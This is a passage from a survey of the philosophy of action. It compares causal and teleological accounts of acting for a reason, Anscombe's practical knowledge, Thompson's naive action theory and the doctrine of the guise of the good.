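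Now suppose that Norm wants both to fetch the hat and to clean the garage, but has not yet formed an intention to do either. The Martians again move him up the ladder. Sehon seems committed to saying that Norm acts this time, because he has the relevant goal and the movement fits it. Yet in the earlier version Norm was just as fond of his hat and just as likely to fetch it if left alone, so fetching it suited him equally well. This version adds only a desire, and if that desire did nothing to move him, it is hard to see how it could make the movement an action.

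### Two answers to Davidson's challenge

Davidson challenged his opponents to say, without mentioning causes, what distinguishes the reason someone acts on from a reason she merely has. Löhrer discusses an example of Mele's in which Al has two reasons to mow his lawn one morning. He wants to mow it that week, and that morning suits his schedule. He also wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. Either reason would justify mowing that morning, but Al acts on only one.

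Löhrer, who worked out part of his answer with Sehon, first denies that we can use the causal theory to identify the reason Al acted on. Because Davidson expected the laws behind reasons and actions to be physical, his theory implies that the mowing had a physical cause but doesn't settle whether that cause was Al's wish for revenge or his wish to keep to his schedule. Davidson could reply that he was explaining what it is for revenge to be Al's reason, whether or not anyone can discover that it was.

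To find out, Sehon and Löhrer ask what Al would have done in different circumstances. If he wanted revenge, we would expect him to wait if he knew that his neighbour was away for the day. If he wanted to keep to his schedule, we would expect him to mow in the afternoon if he had to be somewhere else in the morning. Enough of these questions will usually settle the matter. If they don't, Löhrer says, the causal theorist is no better off, because nobody can read Al's mind or watch a chain of causes run from his brain to the mower, so in practice she has to ask the same questions.

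Capraru reports another answer from Carl Ginet, who holds that a person's reason depends on the intention that accompanies the action. If Al intends, as he mows, to take revenge on his neighbour by mowing, then revenge is his reason, even if the intention does not cause him to mow. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, argues that Elizabeth Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright also offer an alternative to Davidson's account. He adds that Davidson's own theory of how we interpret people does not use the claim that reasons are causes, which helps Sehon, whose principles come from that theory.

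### What makes an explanation true

Asking what Al would have done can mislead us. Suppose he would still have mowed this morning if his neighbour had been away. He may still have mowed today for revenge, to wake her, because with her away he might have mowed for a different reason, such as the convenient time. To know what we can infer about today from the imagined case, we already need to know something about why he mowed today.

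Sehon says that such facts hold because of a further fact, that Al directed his behaviour at one goal and not the other. In his view, this further fact needs nothing non-teleological to make it true. A causal theorist will say instead that one of Al's wishes caused the mowing in the right way. Löhrer calls this a stalemate. Each side can name a fact that would make the correct explanation true, but neither can use its candidate against the other without assuming what is in dispute.

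Stoutland thinks it is confused to ask what makes it true that Al mowed for revenge. On his view, we can give evidence that Al did, but the only answer to what makes it true is the uninformative one that he did. Stoutland may be right about truth in general. But Davidson was asking what the difference between Al's two reasons consists in, and that question doesn't assume that every truth needs something else to make it true.

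### Why everyday psychology works

Sehon discusses an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker in which two people agree to meet at a bar in Chicago in two months, and both turn up. Anyone who knew of the agreement could have predicted the meeting without knowing any neuroscience. Sehon denies that physical science can explain why this everyday way of understanding people works so well. He admits that a theory that derived its principles from physics would be better, other things being equal. But he thinks no such theory is possible, so he accepts the success of everyday psychology as a brute fact.

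Pinker marvelled that we can predict where two distant objects will be months later, to within inches and minutes. Stoutland denies that we predict this. He says we predict that two people will keep an appointment, which they can do by any route and with any number of different movements. They keep it because human beings live by making commitments and relying on those of others. Evolution and upbringing explain why there are creatures who can do this. Being able to give and understand reasons is part of being such a creature, so he does not think everyday psychology needs support from physics.

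However, Sehon may not be able to use this explanation. Stoutland thinks that reasons are causes, though they do not work by general laws. In his example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because he takes her to be poor. He would not have given otherwise, even if no law implies that he will give next time. Similarly, a promise can cause someone to go to Chicago. Sehon denies that reasons produce behaviour. He argues that physical science will eventually trace our bodily movements through an unbroken series of physical causes. A belief could therefore cause a movement only if it were a brain state, and he does not think that beliefs are brain states.

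Stoutland answers that physiology and everyday psychology explain the same movement under different descriptions. Physics can explain why an object fell from a high window, but it does not explain the same event described as a person jumping out. A complete physical account of someone's movements would therefore leave room for another type of causal explanation. If Stoutland is right, Sehon did not need to give up causation to keep everyday psychology independent of physics.

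Capraru thinks that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have met Davidson's challenge, but he poses a new one. People often do what they have reason to do. This is easy to understand if their wishes affect what they do, as when Amelie's wish to see Carol helps get her to Chicago, where Carol is. If wishes have no such effect, it looks like a remarkable coincidence that people so often go where they can satisfy them. On a closely related question, Wilson said it is a fundamental fact about agency that people do not even try something unless they think it might promote some objective. This states the regularity that Capraru wants explained. Wilson could add that reasons cause actions, since he never ruled that out, but Sehon could not.

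### Keeping causes without starting from desires

Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, combines goals and causes in a different way from Davidson. On Stout's account, an action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is objectively the rational thing to do. Suppose that Boris returned a jacket because he could not afford it. If he had been richer, the same process would have led him to keep it. Stout takes the state of Boris's finances to be his real reason, whereas many philosophers would say that the real reason was his belief that he could not afford the jacket, and that his finances matter only because they led to this belief.

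Stout keeps causation because people who ask why something happened want to know what made it happen, and an answer like "because he could not afford it" can satisfy them. He agrees that behaviour is intentional if and only if the right intention causes it in a non-deviant way. But he does not think this can explain what intentional behaviour is. To say that Boris intends to save money is to say how he would behave in an indefinite number of situations, so we have to understand purposeful behaviour before we can understand intentions.

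This gives Stout a good answer to Capraru, since a process that adapts to what is rational will regularly produce actions that fit the agent's reasons. False beliefs are harder for him to accommodate. If Boris misread his bank statement and could have afforded the jacket, poverty cannot explain why he returned it, but his belief that he was poor can. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that neither model fits every case. On his view, facts explain actions done without awareness of any reasons, while actions done because the agent is aware of reasons need to be explained by mental states.

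Arthur Collins, in "Action, Causality, and Teleological Explanation" (1984), tries to explain action without appealing to desires or causes. He grants that people usually want the results they act for, but he denies that we refer to this want when we give their reasons. We refer to the result itself, and we imply that the agent would have compensated for at least some obstacles to it. Collins models this compensation on the way a body keeps its temperature steady. A helmsman compensates in a similar way when he turns the wheel to hold his course against a shift in the wind.

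Turning on a light seems different, because nothing threatens to put the light out. Collins replies that the action makes up for the fact that the room would not have lit up by itself. He adds that circumstances sometimes block an action that normally works, and that we expect the person to try something else if the switch fails. This is close to what Frankfurt calls guidance.

Grigore (2025), in *Explaining Actions*, asks how Collins can tell compensation from coincidence. A living body may stay at the same temperature because it responds to the cold, but another object might do so because the cold does not affect it. In the body's case, a causal chain connects the cold with the response. Collins accepts this, but he is not sure that the wind causes the helmsman to turn the wheel. He thinks it is enough that the helmsman would not have turned it if the wind had not shifted. Grigore objects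 that this counterfactual shows that there is some connection but not what it is. The light switch example adds a difficulty, because a body returns to a temperature it had before, whereas the lit room is only a possibility when the person reaches for the switch.

Grigore concludes only that Collins needs to explain what it is to respond to something, not that he is wrong about action. Collins could adopt Stout's account and accept that the wind causes the helmsman to act, through a process that keeps the boat on course. He could still say that when we explain the turn of the wheel by the course the helmsman is holding, we cite a result and not a cause.

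### Ends without representations

Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, accepts that actions have efficient causes but denies that these make them intentional. He argues that behaviour is intentional because it occurs for the sake of an end, which the agent need not have in mind beforehand. His view therefore covers a spider spinning its web, since he finds it more credible that the spider acts for an end than that it has desires and intentions. Sehon attributes goals more sparingly. He thinks that cats have goals, because food and being let out are plainly of value to them, but that evolution can explain what a wasp does without attributing goals to it.

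In one of Huoranszki's examples, a doctor taps a patient's knee to test his reflexes. The patient hopes that his leg will rise by reflex, and it does. He moved his leg and got what he wanted, but he did not raise it intentionally, because he did not raise it for the sake of that end. If he had, the movement would not have been the reflex he hoped for. The example is a good objection to the view that a movement is intentional whenever the agent causes it. It has less force against Davidson, who can say that the patient's hope did not cause the leg to rise.

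Omissions may support Huoranszki's view better. After his condemnation, Socrates intentionally stayed in Athens when he could have escaped to Megara. To stay, he did not have to move his body or cause anything to happen, so a theory that defines an action as a movement with the right causes does not cover this case. A causal theorist can extend the theory and say that Socrates's judgement about what was right kept him there, but she would then need to explain how a judgement causes someone not to leave.

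Huoranszki also has to explain why some things that happen in us for an end are not actions. When someone runs on a hot day, she sweats in order to cool down, but she does not sweat intentionally. He says the difference is that she is not trying to sweat. If I press a key in order to save a document, my trying to save it is pressing the key, not a mental act that comes before the movement. To try to do something, in this sense, is to do everything one can in the circumstances for the sake of doing it.

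This definition excludes sweating only if we already know whose doing it is. The runner's body does what it can to cool her, and we need to explain why that does not count as her trying to cool herself. Frankfurt faced the same problem with the dilation of the pupils. An end explains what the sweating and the running are for, but not why only the running is the runner's action.

### Is the argument a stalemate?

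In 2006, Löhrer thought the dispute had ended in stalemate because causal theorists had no way to explain in causal terms what makes a causal chain deviant, and teleologists had no reliable way to find out which goal someone was pursuing. The same behaviour can serve different goals, and a goal can be reached in many ways, so it may be unclear whether someone was pursuing one goal in an odd way or pursuing another.

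Löhrer also objects that Sehon reasons backwards. People normally start with an end and look for means, whereas Sehon's instructions start with what someone did and look for an end that would make good sense of it. Löhrer compares this to the Jesuits in Pascal's satire, who permit a duel by saying that one fights to defend one's honour and not for revenge. The comparison is unfair to Sehon's method of interpretation, because an interpreter has to start from what she can observe. But it does show that a method for discovering people's goals does not explain what it is to have one.

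Löhrer suggested tying ends more closely to means. On this view, someone who has an end must have some idea of what would count as achieving it, and there are correct ways of pursuing it. A government that bombs a country to bring peace might then have to ask whether it is pursuing the same end as those who negotiate. Löhrer conceded that this idealises how people act and that it suits producing things more than going to a café to meet friends.

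By 2016, he had sided with the teleologists, and he spoke of a stalemate only about what makes an explanation true. Even this narrower verdict covers two questions that we should separate. Neither side is ahead on the first, which is whether we can define acting for a goal in other terms. Causal theorists have not explained what "the right way" is without bringing goals back in, and Sehon does not try to define directing behaviour at a goal.

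The causal side has the stronger case on whether reasons help to produce actions. Norm's case and the regular fit between what people want and what they do both suggest that reasons do, and a teleologist can accept this. Wilson allowed for it, and Stout and Stoutland both say that reasons can be causes but deny that this tells us what acting for a goal is. Sehon's stricter view is harder to defend. If Al's wish for revenge had nothing to do with his getting the mower out, it is hard to see why we should say that he mowed for revenge and not because the morning was convenient.

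## Is an action explained by the larger action it belongs to?

If someone asked Al why he was mowing his lawn, he might answer, "I'm getting back at my neighbour." He would be describing a larger action that he is already carrying out by mowing, rather than a wish he had before he fetched the mower or a result that will come later. Elizabeth Anscombe gave answers like this a central place in the philosophy of action in the 1950s, and Michael Thompson has since argued that they are the basic way of explaining what people do. On Thompson's view, someone who acts for an end is already bringing it about, so the explanation does not have to appeal to a future result.

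### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She saw that this definition could be circular, since we may not understand what a reason for acting is unless we already understand intentional action. So she looked at the ways people reject the question.

One way is to answer, "I didn't know I was doing that." In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus could say this about striking his father, although he struck the man intentionally.

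A person can also reject the question by saying that the movement was involuntary. This word is as hard to explain as "intentional", so Anscombe described one group of involuntary movements without using it. When people jerk as they fall asleep, for example, they know about the jerk without observing it, but they can learn what causes such jerks only by observation.

Sometimes a person does know the cause without observation, as when she says, "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." Anscombe called this a mental cause and distinguished it from a reason. A man who kills someone for killing his brother is also responding to something in the past, but his reason involves ideas of good and harm, since he thinks of the killing as repaying a harm. The startled person has no such thought about knocking over the cup. Anscombe allowed that the distinction is not always sharp, as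 when someone puts a thing down because another person told him to.

Someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts the question. He allows that he might have had a reason and reports that he had none. But Anscombe argued that if nobody could ever give any other answer, there would be no intentional actions. Intentional action therefore depends on people sometimes doing one thing in order to do another.

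### The man at the pump

Anscombe's main example is a man who is pumping water into the tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house run a government that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes that better men will take power when they die. He has told the man at the pump all this. Anyone who keeps asking the man "Why?" can collect a series of descriptions of what he is doing:

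- A: He is moving his arm up and down.
- B: He is working the pump.
- C: He is replenishing the water supply.
- D: He is poisoning the inhabitants.

Each description after the first gives an intention with which the man does what the previous one describes, and the last gives the intention of the whole series. He performs one action under four descriptions, as Davidson's man at the light switch does. Davidson appealed to a desire and belief that cause the action, but Anscombe appealed to the order of means and ends. She identified this order with the one in Aristotle's practical syllogism, and she thought it absurd to read a fully written-out syllogism as a record of an agent's thoughts.

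The man is also casting a shadow on a rockery with his arm, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. He may notice this, but he is not pumping in order to cast the shadow, so casting it has no place in the series. He is also making the pump click in a curious rhythm, just for fun. He does that intentionally, but not as a step towards poisoning anyone.

Suppose he knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." If this is true, the series stops at C, and he is not poisoning the people intentionally even though he knows that the water will kill them. But he cannot make it true just by saying it. Schwenkler's *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* discusses a test Anscombe proposes, which is to tell the man that the poison is old and won't work. He has no reason to mind if he was only doing his job, but he will probably be annoyed or look for fresh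 poison if he wanted the people dead. Anscombe admits that he might hide his reaction or drop the plan, so the test is not conclusive. The test is much like the questions Sehon and Löhrer ask about Al.

### Practical knowledge

Anscombe held that agents know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, and she called this practical knowledge. The man at the pump, for example, knows that he is pumping without watching his arm. This is puzzling, because the pumping is an event that anybody nearby could watch. Anscombe thought he knows the pumping itself in this way, and not only his intention to pump. When a person acts intentionally, she wrote, "I do what happens". She rejected the view that he has to observe everything beyond his intention, because it makes the real action something inside him and the movement at the pump a mere effect.

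In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it. The shopper has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be silly for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. Similarly, if a man says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, she says the mistake is in what he did.

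If an agent says what he thinks he is doing but fails to do it, his words are untrue. Anscombe sometimes writes as if his practical knowledge would be the same despite the failure. Schwenkler replies that nobody can know something false, and he finds other passages in which she accepts this. Practical knowledge, like all knowledge, must then agree with the facts. It differs from the knowledge of a detective who watches the agent because the facts depend partly on the agent's knowledge.

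Anscombe took this idea from medieval philosophy. Thomas Aquinas held that things exist because God knows them, so God does not get his knowledge from them. He compared God to an architect, who knows a house before anyone builds it, while visitors learn about it from the finished building. Anscombe borrowed his description of practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands". Her own example is a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. If the builders obey him, he knows what they are doing because he decided what they would do.

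Aquinas thought that a person's knowledge of how to make something is fully practical only when the person aims to make it. A builder might work out how to construct a house just because the problem interests him. He could use what he knows, but he is not aiming to build anything. Schwenkler takes this aim to be the most important part of Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge. The man at the pump may know about the shadow on the rockery, but this knowledge is not practical, because he is not trying to produce the shadow.

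### Which kind of cause?

If "cause" here means efficient cause, Anscombe's phrase seems to get the order of cause and effect backwards, since a person's knowledge that she is pumping would have to bring about the pumping. David Velleman, whom Schwenkler quotes, complained that Anscombe's conception appears "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious".

Many recent readers take practical knowledge to be a formal cause, meaning that it makes an action the kind of action it is. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti moves her hand, cracks an egg, makes a soufflé and prepares her daughter's breakfast. Someone making an omelette for lunch could make the same movements. On this reading, Vashti's movements are part of making a soufflé because she understands them that way, much as chalk marks are part of a sentence because of what they mean. Reece gave desire a similar role in his account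 of Aristotle.

Kieran Setiya gives the formal reading a narrower scope in *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016). He argues that Anscombe took practical knowledge to be a formal cause only where the description of what happens is, by its form, a description of someone carrying out an intention. "Paying a gas bill" seems to be such a description, but "making a noise" does not, because people and machines can make noises without intending anything.

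Wittgenstein's example of leaves blown about by the wind shows what the formal reading leaves unexplained. He imagined the leaves saying to themselves, "Now I'll go this way". Even if their thoughts always matched their movements, the leaves would not be moving on purpose, because the wind would have carried them to the same places without the thoughts. Schwenkler concludes that practical knowledge must also affect how the agent moves. If the shopper realises that he has picked up margarine, he puts it back and looks for butter, whereas someone who picked up the packet just to see what it was would only change his belief about what was in it.

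This is close to what Frankfurt called guidance. In a separate chapter, *Practical Knowledge*, Schwenkler argues that Anscombe meant practical knowledge to be both the formal and the efficient cause of an action. That is more plausible than either reading alone, because the formal cause distinguishes Vashti's soufflé from an omelette and the efficient cause distinguishes her from the leaves. But a causal theorist could agree that an efficient cause distinguishes her from the leaves and say that this cause is her intention rather than her knowledge. Similarly, she could say that the shopper puts the margarine back because he intends to buy butter, and that his knowledge only makes him aware that he has not yet done so. Schwenkler leaves open whether practical knowledge offers a real alternative to explaining actions by beliefs and desires.

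### Breaking eggs to make an omelette

Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) offers an alternative. It starts from a distinction between naive and sophisticated explanations of action, which Speaks explains in *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (2009). A naive explanation explains one action by another, as in "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." A sophisticated explanation mentions what the agent wants, as in "I'm breaking those eggs because I want to make an omelette."

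Davidson would treat the naive explanation as a short way of giving the sophisticated one. Thompson thinks the naive one is more basic. According to the review of *Life and Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that actions are fundamentally what make sense of other actions. Wanting and intending still appear in some explanations, but he denies that they are states of the agent.

Thompson compares naive explanation to barter. People can exchange goods without money or credit, but they could not have credit unless they already had a practice of exchange. It would be absurd to insist that every swap is really two people giving each other credit and cancelling the debts. He thinks philosophers make the same kind of mistake when they insist on finding a desire behind every naive explanation.

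Naive explanation directly answers the puzzle of how an end that does not yet exist can explain an action. When the cook breaks the eggs, there is no omelette, but she is already making one, and breaking the eggs is part of making it. The explanation therefore refers to something that is going on now. It holds even if the telephone rings and she never finishes, because it is still true that she was making an omelette. As Anscombe put it, "A man can be doing something which he nevertheless does not do". The end explains what the cook does in the way a whole explains one of its parts, so it does not have to move her hands. She is like Aristotle's seedling, which is already growing into a tree although there is no tree yet.

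However, the cook is making an omelette before any omelette exists. The eggs in the bowl would look the same if she were making a cake, so something must determine which she is making. It seems to be something about her, and a causal theorist will say it is her intention. Thompson's answer works only if we can understand what she is doing without treating her intention as a separate state that causes it. If we cannot, the naive explanation, that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, is true but depends on the kind of explanation it was supposed to replace.

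The word "because" can also connect two things a person is doing without giving her reason for either. An abstract in the *AIL4 abstract booklet*, from a philosophy workshop, gives the example of Sue, who is driving erratically because she is looking at her phone. Her erratic driving is not part of looking at her phone in the way that breaking eggs is part of making an omelette. The abstract suggests that the agent must be able to give a genuine first-person explanation of her reason. Using the word "I" is not enough, as another of its examples shows: "I am gaining weight because I am drinking a milkshake every day". The speaker is reporting an effect of what he does, as a doctor might. A cook who says she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette is saying what she is up to, and her explanation relies on her practical knowledge as well as on the relation of part and whole.

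### Basic actions

If larger actions explain smaller ones, we might expect some actions to contain no smaller ones. A basic action is one that a person does intentionally, but not by intentionally doing something else. Basic actions seem necessary, because someone who always had to do something else first could never begin. Davidson called them "primitive" actions and took them to be bodily movements, in a broad sense that includes standing still. For the man at the light switch, the primitive action is moving his finger.

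Thompson argues against basic actions with the example of someone pushing a stone along a path. She pushes it to the halfway point because she is pushing it to the end. The same is true of the first quarter, and of any shorter stretch. A push that takes time always seems to contain a smaller push that the larger one explains. This need not stop her from beginning, because the smaller pushes are parts of what she is doing, not preparations she must complete beforehand.

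One reply is that some actions are too brief to have parts of this kind. The blog post *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011) considers blinking and reading a word at a glance. The blogger suspects Thompson would question whether these are intentional actions at all, and would say that if they are, there is more to them than a single indivisible movement.

The blogger suspects Thompson would ask whether these are intentional actions at all, and would say that if they are, they involve more than a single indivisible movement.

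Douglas Lavin raises a deeper objection in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2012). He argues that the idea of basic action, though it seems like harmless common sense, brings with it a disputable picture of bodily action on which the causal theory depends. In that picture, an action consists of a mere event and a state of mind that causes it. An agent can work out how to make an omelette and how to break an egg, but she can't work out how to perform a basic action. She just sets it off, and has no more control over its stages than a spectator. Lavin concludes that basic actions would leave agents alienated from what they do.

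A causal theorist can reply that skill takes over where reasoning stops, a common picture that Will Small examines in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*. A practised typist decides which word to write but not how to move each finger. She is still hardly a spectator of her own movements, because she notices when she hits the wrong key and corrects it. This answers the charge of alienation well, provided that her intention controls the movement throughout and does not just start it. The causal theorist can even accept what Thompson says about the stone, since an intention to push it to the end of the path could cause every stretch of the push, however short.

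Davidson's discussion of shoelaces is more awkward for the causal side. Most people cannot say how they move their fingers when they tie their laces. Davidson answered that they do know one description of the movement: "I move my body in just the way required to tie my shoelaces". He thought this was enough, because we can pick out a cause by mentioning its effect. But then people understand their finger movements only as part of tying their laces, which is the order of explanation Thompson defends.

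### The carbon copier

Anscombe claims that agents know what they are intentionally doing. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, calls a counterexample from Davidson the most influential criticism of this claim. A man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies, but he has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. Davidson says that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it.

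Thompson replies that people don't normally make copies this way. A man who needs ten will look through the sheets when he has finished, and if only six are legible, he will put in fresh paper and write the text out again. He may need five rounds, but from the first faint impression he is making ten copies and knows it, even though he doesn't know how far he has got.

This works for anyone who can check and try again. But suppose the man has one sheet of each kind and must post the copies unseen. If all ten come out, many people would still say that he made them intentionally. A defender of Anscombe could answer that his success is partly luck, and to that degree less intentional. Schwenkler finds this answer unconvincing, because doing something intentionally requires less reliability than knowing that one is doing it.

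Schwenkler adds a case in which the agent needs observation to know what he is doing now, not only what he has achieved. The man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, so he watches a gauge that measures the poison in the tank. When the reading rises, he learns that he is poisoning the water. Schwenkler still counts this as practical knowledge, because the man uses it to keep his action on course. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up Anscombe's claim that practical knowledge never rests on observation.

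Setiya raises a different worry, about what entitles an agent to believe that she is doing something, or will do it, before she has evidence. Believing that you will do something because you have decided to can look like wishful thinking. An approaching squall gives Davidson's sailor a reason to reef the mainsail, but it is not in itself evidence that he will. Setiya's answer appeals to know-how. A sailor who knows how to reef a sail may be entitled to trust that he will do what he has decided to do, whereas a beginner is not. This would protect practical knowledge of familiar tasks, but it helps little with the case of the man with the carbon paper.

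Sarah Paul raises two further doubts, which Schwenkler discusses. The first is that people sometimes do something intentionally with no confidence that they are succeeding. Schwenkler accepts this and requires only that they think they have some chance of success. The second is that if an intention is a kind of knowledge, an agent seems to intend everything she knows she is bringing about, including side effects such as the noise of the pump. Schwenkler replies that two pieces of knowledge can play different roles. The man would do something about it if the water stopped flowing, but he would not try to restore the noise if the pump fell silent.

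### Failed actions and actions not yet begun

Failure is a problem for Thompson as well as Anscombe. Suppose the pipe has a hole and the water is running into the ground. The man is not replenishing the supply, so we cannot explain his pumping by saying that he is. We can still say that he wants to replenish it. A causal theorist may add that if his wanting explains the pumping when the pipe leaks, it should also explain the pumping when the pipe is sound, since the man is no different.

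Speaks connects sophisticated theories of action with the argument from illusion, which starts from the fact that people sometimes seem to see things that are not there and concludes that even in normal cases they are directly aware only of an appearance. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and Thompson could likewise deny that the two cases of pumping must have the same explanation. He could also point out that the man with the leaking pipe is doing something larger than pumping: he is trying to replenish the supply. Huoranszki argued that trying to do something need not be a mental act that comes before the movement. If so, an unfinished action can explain the pumping in both cases, although the causal theorist will want to know what makes the pumping an attempt to replenish the supply rather than to do something else.

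A person can also intend to do something without having begun. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* quotes Anscombe's remark that a man may form an intention and do nothing to carry it out, because something prevents him or he changes his mind. Davidson called this pure intending. He had once expected to explain it in terms of acting with an intention, but came to think pure intending was the more basic notion. He later held that intending to do something is judging that an action of that kind is desirable, given what one believes about the future.

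Thompson can reply that if someone has done nothing, there is no action to explain, and that once she does something, there is a larger action for it to belong to. Suppose a woman decides at New Year to walk across the Alps in July, and buys a map in March. Buying the map is the first step in her expedition, so we can give a naive explanation of it. But if the expedition begins with the purchase, it cannot have led her to the shop. Her decision could have, because she made it two months earlier. The naive explanation identifies the purchase as part of the expedition, but we still seem to need the decision to explain why she started.

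The series of larger actions also comes to an end. The cook can explain breaking the eggs by saying that she is making an omelette, but if someone asks why she is making an omelette, there may be no larger action for her to cite. According to the blog post on Thompson, he can allow this because he claims that every action can explain smaller ones, not that every action has a larger one to explain it. The post also mentions the suggestion that the agent's life explains the widest actions. Anscombe answered that the questions stop when the agent says what is desirable about the thing she wants. Even a man who wanted a saucer of mud would owe us some account of what was good about having it.

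## Must a goal seem good to the agent it moves?

Anscombe's question to the man with the saucer of mud rests on an old doctrine called the guise of the good, which holds that whatever an agent desires or intentionally pursues appears good to it in some respect. Most Western philosophers from Socrates to Kant accepted the doctrine, but many philosophers now assume it is false, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sergio Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good* (2007).

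The idea that an end attracts an agent seems to depend on the doctrine that a goal must appear good to the agent it moves. A push moves a ball whether or not moving is good for the ball, but an object of desire moves a person only because she wants it, so we can ask why she wants this thing and not another. If attraction is the right model, part of the answer should be something about the object that makes it fit to be desired. But if people can be drawn just as strongly to things in which they see nothing good, the attraction seems to come from their state of mind and not from the end, which would make it another kind of push.

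### The apparent good

In *De Anima* III.10, Aristotle says that what produces movement is always the object of desire, "but this is either the good or the apparent good". *On the Motion of Animals* adds that a seeming good can take the place of a real one, and that the pleasant is a seeming good. He has to allow for apparent goods because people make mistakes. A man who thinks poison is wine reaches for the cup just as he would if it held wine.

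In *Goodness and Desire*, Boyle and Lavin (2010) quote Aquinas's version of the doctrine, in which the will needs only that its object "be apprehended as good". On their reading, Aquinas distinguishes three kinds of living thing. A plant by nature tends towards what suits it. An animal pursues particular things that it perceives and that are good for it, without thinking of them as good. Only a rational creature acts on a conception of its own good. The doctrine in its full form therefore applies to people but not to Aristotle's thirsty dog, which needs the water to be good for it but does not need to think of it as good.

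If a goal need only seem good, it is harder to say that the good itself moves the agent. Suárez faced this problem in discussing the thief who steals to give alms. When a man reaches for a cup that he wrongly believes contains wine, there is no wine to draw him, and one may suspect that the appearance alone moves him even when the wine is real. A causal theorist can accept that a goal must appear good to the agent and treat that appearance as an efficient cause.

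### What the man with the mud owes us

Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. She thought that anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or he wants something to call his own. She called an answer that ends such questions a desirability characterization. The man may be wrong that the mud has the feature he names, but the feature must really be "one of the many forms of good".

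A similar example, from Warren Quinn, is a man with an unaccountable impulse to turn on every radio he sees. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, uses it to show what desire is normally like. Acting on a bare urge feels mechanical and alien, whereas acting on a desire makes sense to the person who has it. T. M. Scanlon concludes that desiring something involves a tendency to see something good in it. Boyle and Lavin agree but think such examples show only which states English speakers are willing to call desires. A defender of the doctrine should explain why desire has to be like this.

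"Good" has a wide meaning in these discussions. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, imagines a miner who votes against closing his colliery, though he has no hope of keeping it open, and says he is voting on principle. The miner might deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and Raz counts that as seeing value in it. The doctrine also does not imply that people are decent, and Raz remarks that it fits Hitler and religious fanatics more easily than the neighbourhood grocer.

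Raz also gives the example of Johnny, a grown man who slaps the bathwater because he is pretending to be a fish. Johnny is puzzled when someone suggests that there is value in this. Raz says that Johnny does believe there is, and admits that the main evidence for this belief is the doctrine itself. He compares this to a case in which we know that Johnny believes his brother is a bachelor and infer that he believes his brother is unmarried. Inferring Johnny's belief about value from the doctrine is legitimate if the doctrine is a conceptual truth, as Raz thinks, but then Johnny's play cannot also be evidence for the doctrine.

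### Desiring the bad

Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, summarises the objectors' complaint: human action is not always so straightforward. The most familiar complication is acting against one's own judgement. It is not the most serious, because the doctrine requires only that an agent see something good in what she does, not that she think it best. Someone who eats a dessert she thinks she should refuse still sees something good in eating it, since she finds it tasty.

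Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) describes people who seem to want harm for its own sake. When we are furious, jealous or hurt, he says, we often seek to harm someone, not always the person who hurt us. A man whose day has gone badly may ruin the little he managed to get done. Gary Watson adds two examples of people who place no value on what they want. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, and a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath.

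Boyle and Lavin reply to Stocker that the good lies in what the jealous man is seeking. He wants to get even with his rival, which is a way, however distorted, of seeking justice. He need not think that the rival's injury is good or that it will lead to anything good. They extend this to the man who takes revenge on his day, since people sometimes act out a fantasy of paying back a thing that cannot have wronged them. This is a good account of spite, which usually involves some sense of injury.

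It fits the mother less well. One could say that relief from the crying seems good to her, but Hawkins objects that this changes the example, because what tempts her is drowning the baby. Hawkins also does not want to say that the mother believes both that drowning the baby would be good and that it would be bad, which would treat her temptation as a contradiction in her beliefs.

Tenenbaum offers an answer by comparing desire with perception. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Likewise, an action can appear good to someone who does not believe it is. The mother's desire presents drowning the baby as good, though she judges that it is not. Boyle and Lavin use this idea to restate the traditional view that wanting what one thinks worthless is a kind of mutiny, in which appetite presents something as desirable while reason denies that it is.

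This protects the doctrine from many counterexamples, but it raises two problems. First, toddlers want things before they have the concept of goodness, so it is unclear how anything could appear to them *as good*. Hawkins thinks that the comparison with perception cannot solve this problem and that the evaluative content of desire must be more primitive than that of belief. Second, *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* argues that we needed the doctrine to explain how desires make actions rational, and that treating desires as appearances fails to explain it. The stick example suggests why. Once I know that the stick is straight, its looking bent gives me no reason to treat it as bent.

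### Aiming at a thing and judging it good

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square" who does nothing on purpose unless he sees some value in it. He traces this picture to an attempt to combine two explanations of action. In one, a man looks at his watch because he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him. The thought "I know the time" does not itself favour looking, since a man with an aversion to knowing the time could have the same thought and avoid looking. In the other, a person acts because he grasps something that justifies what he does.

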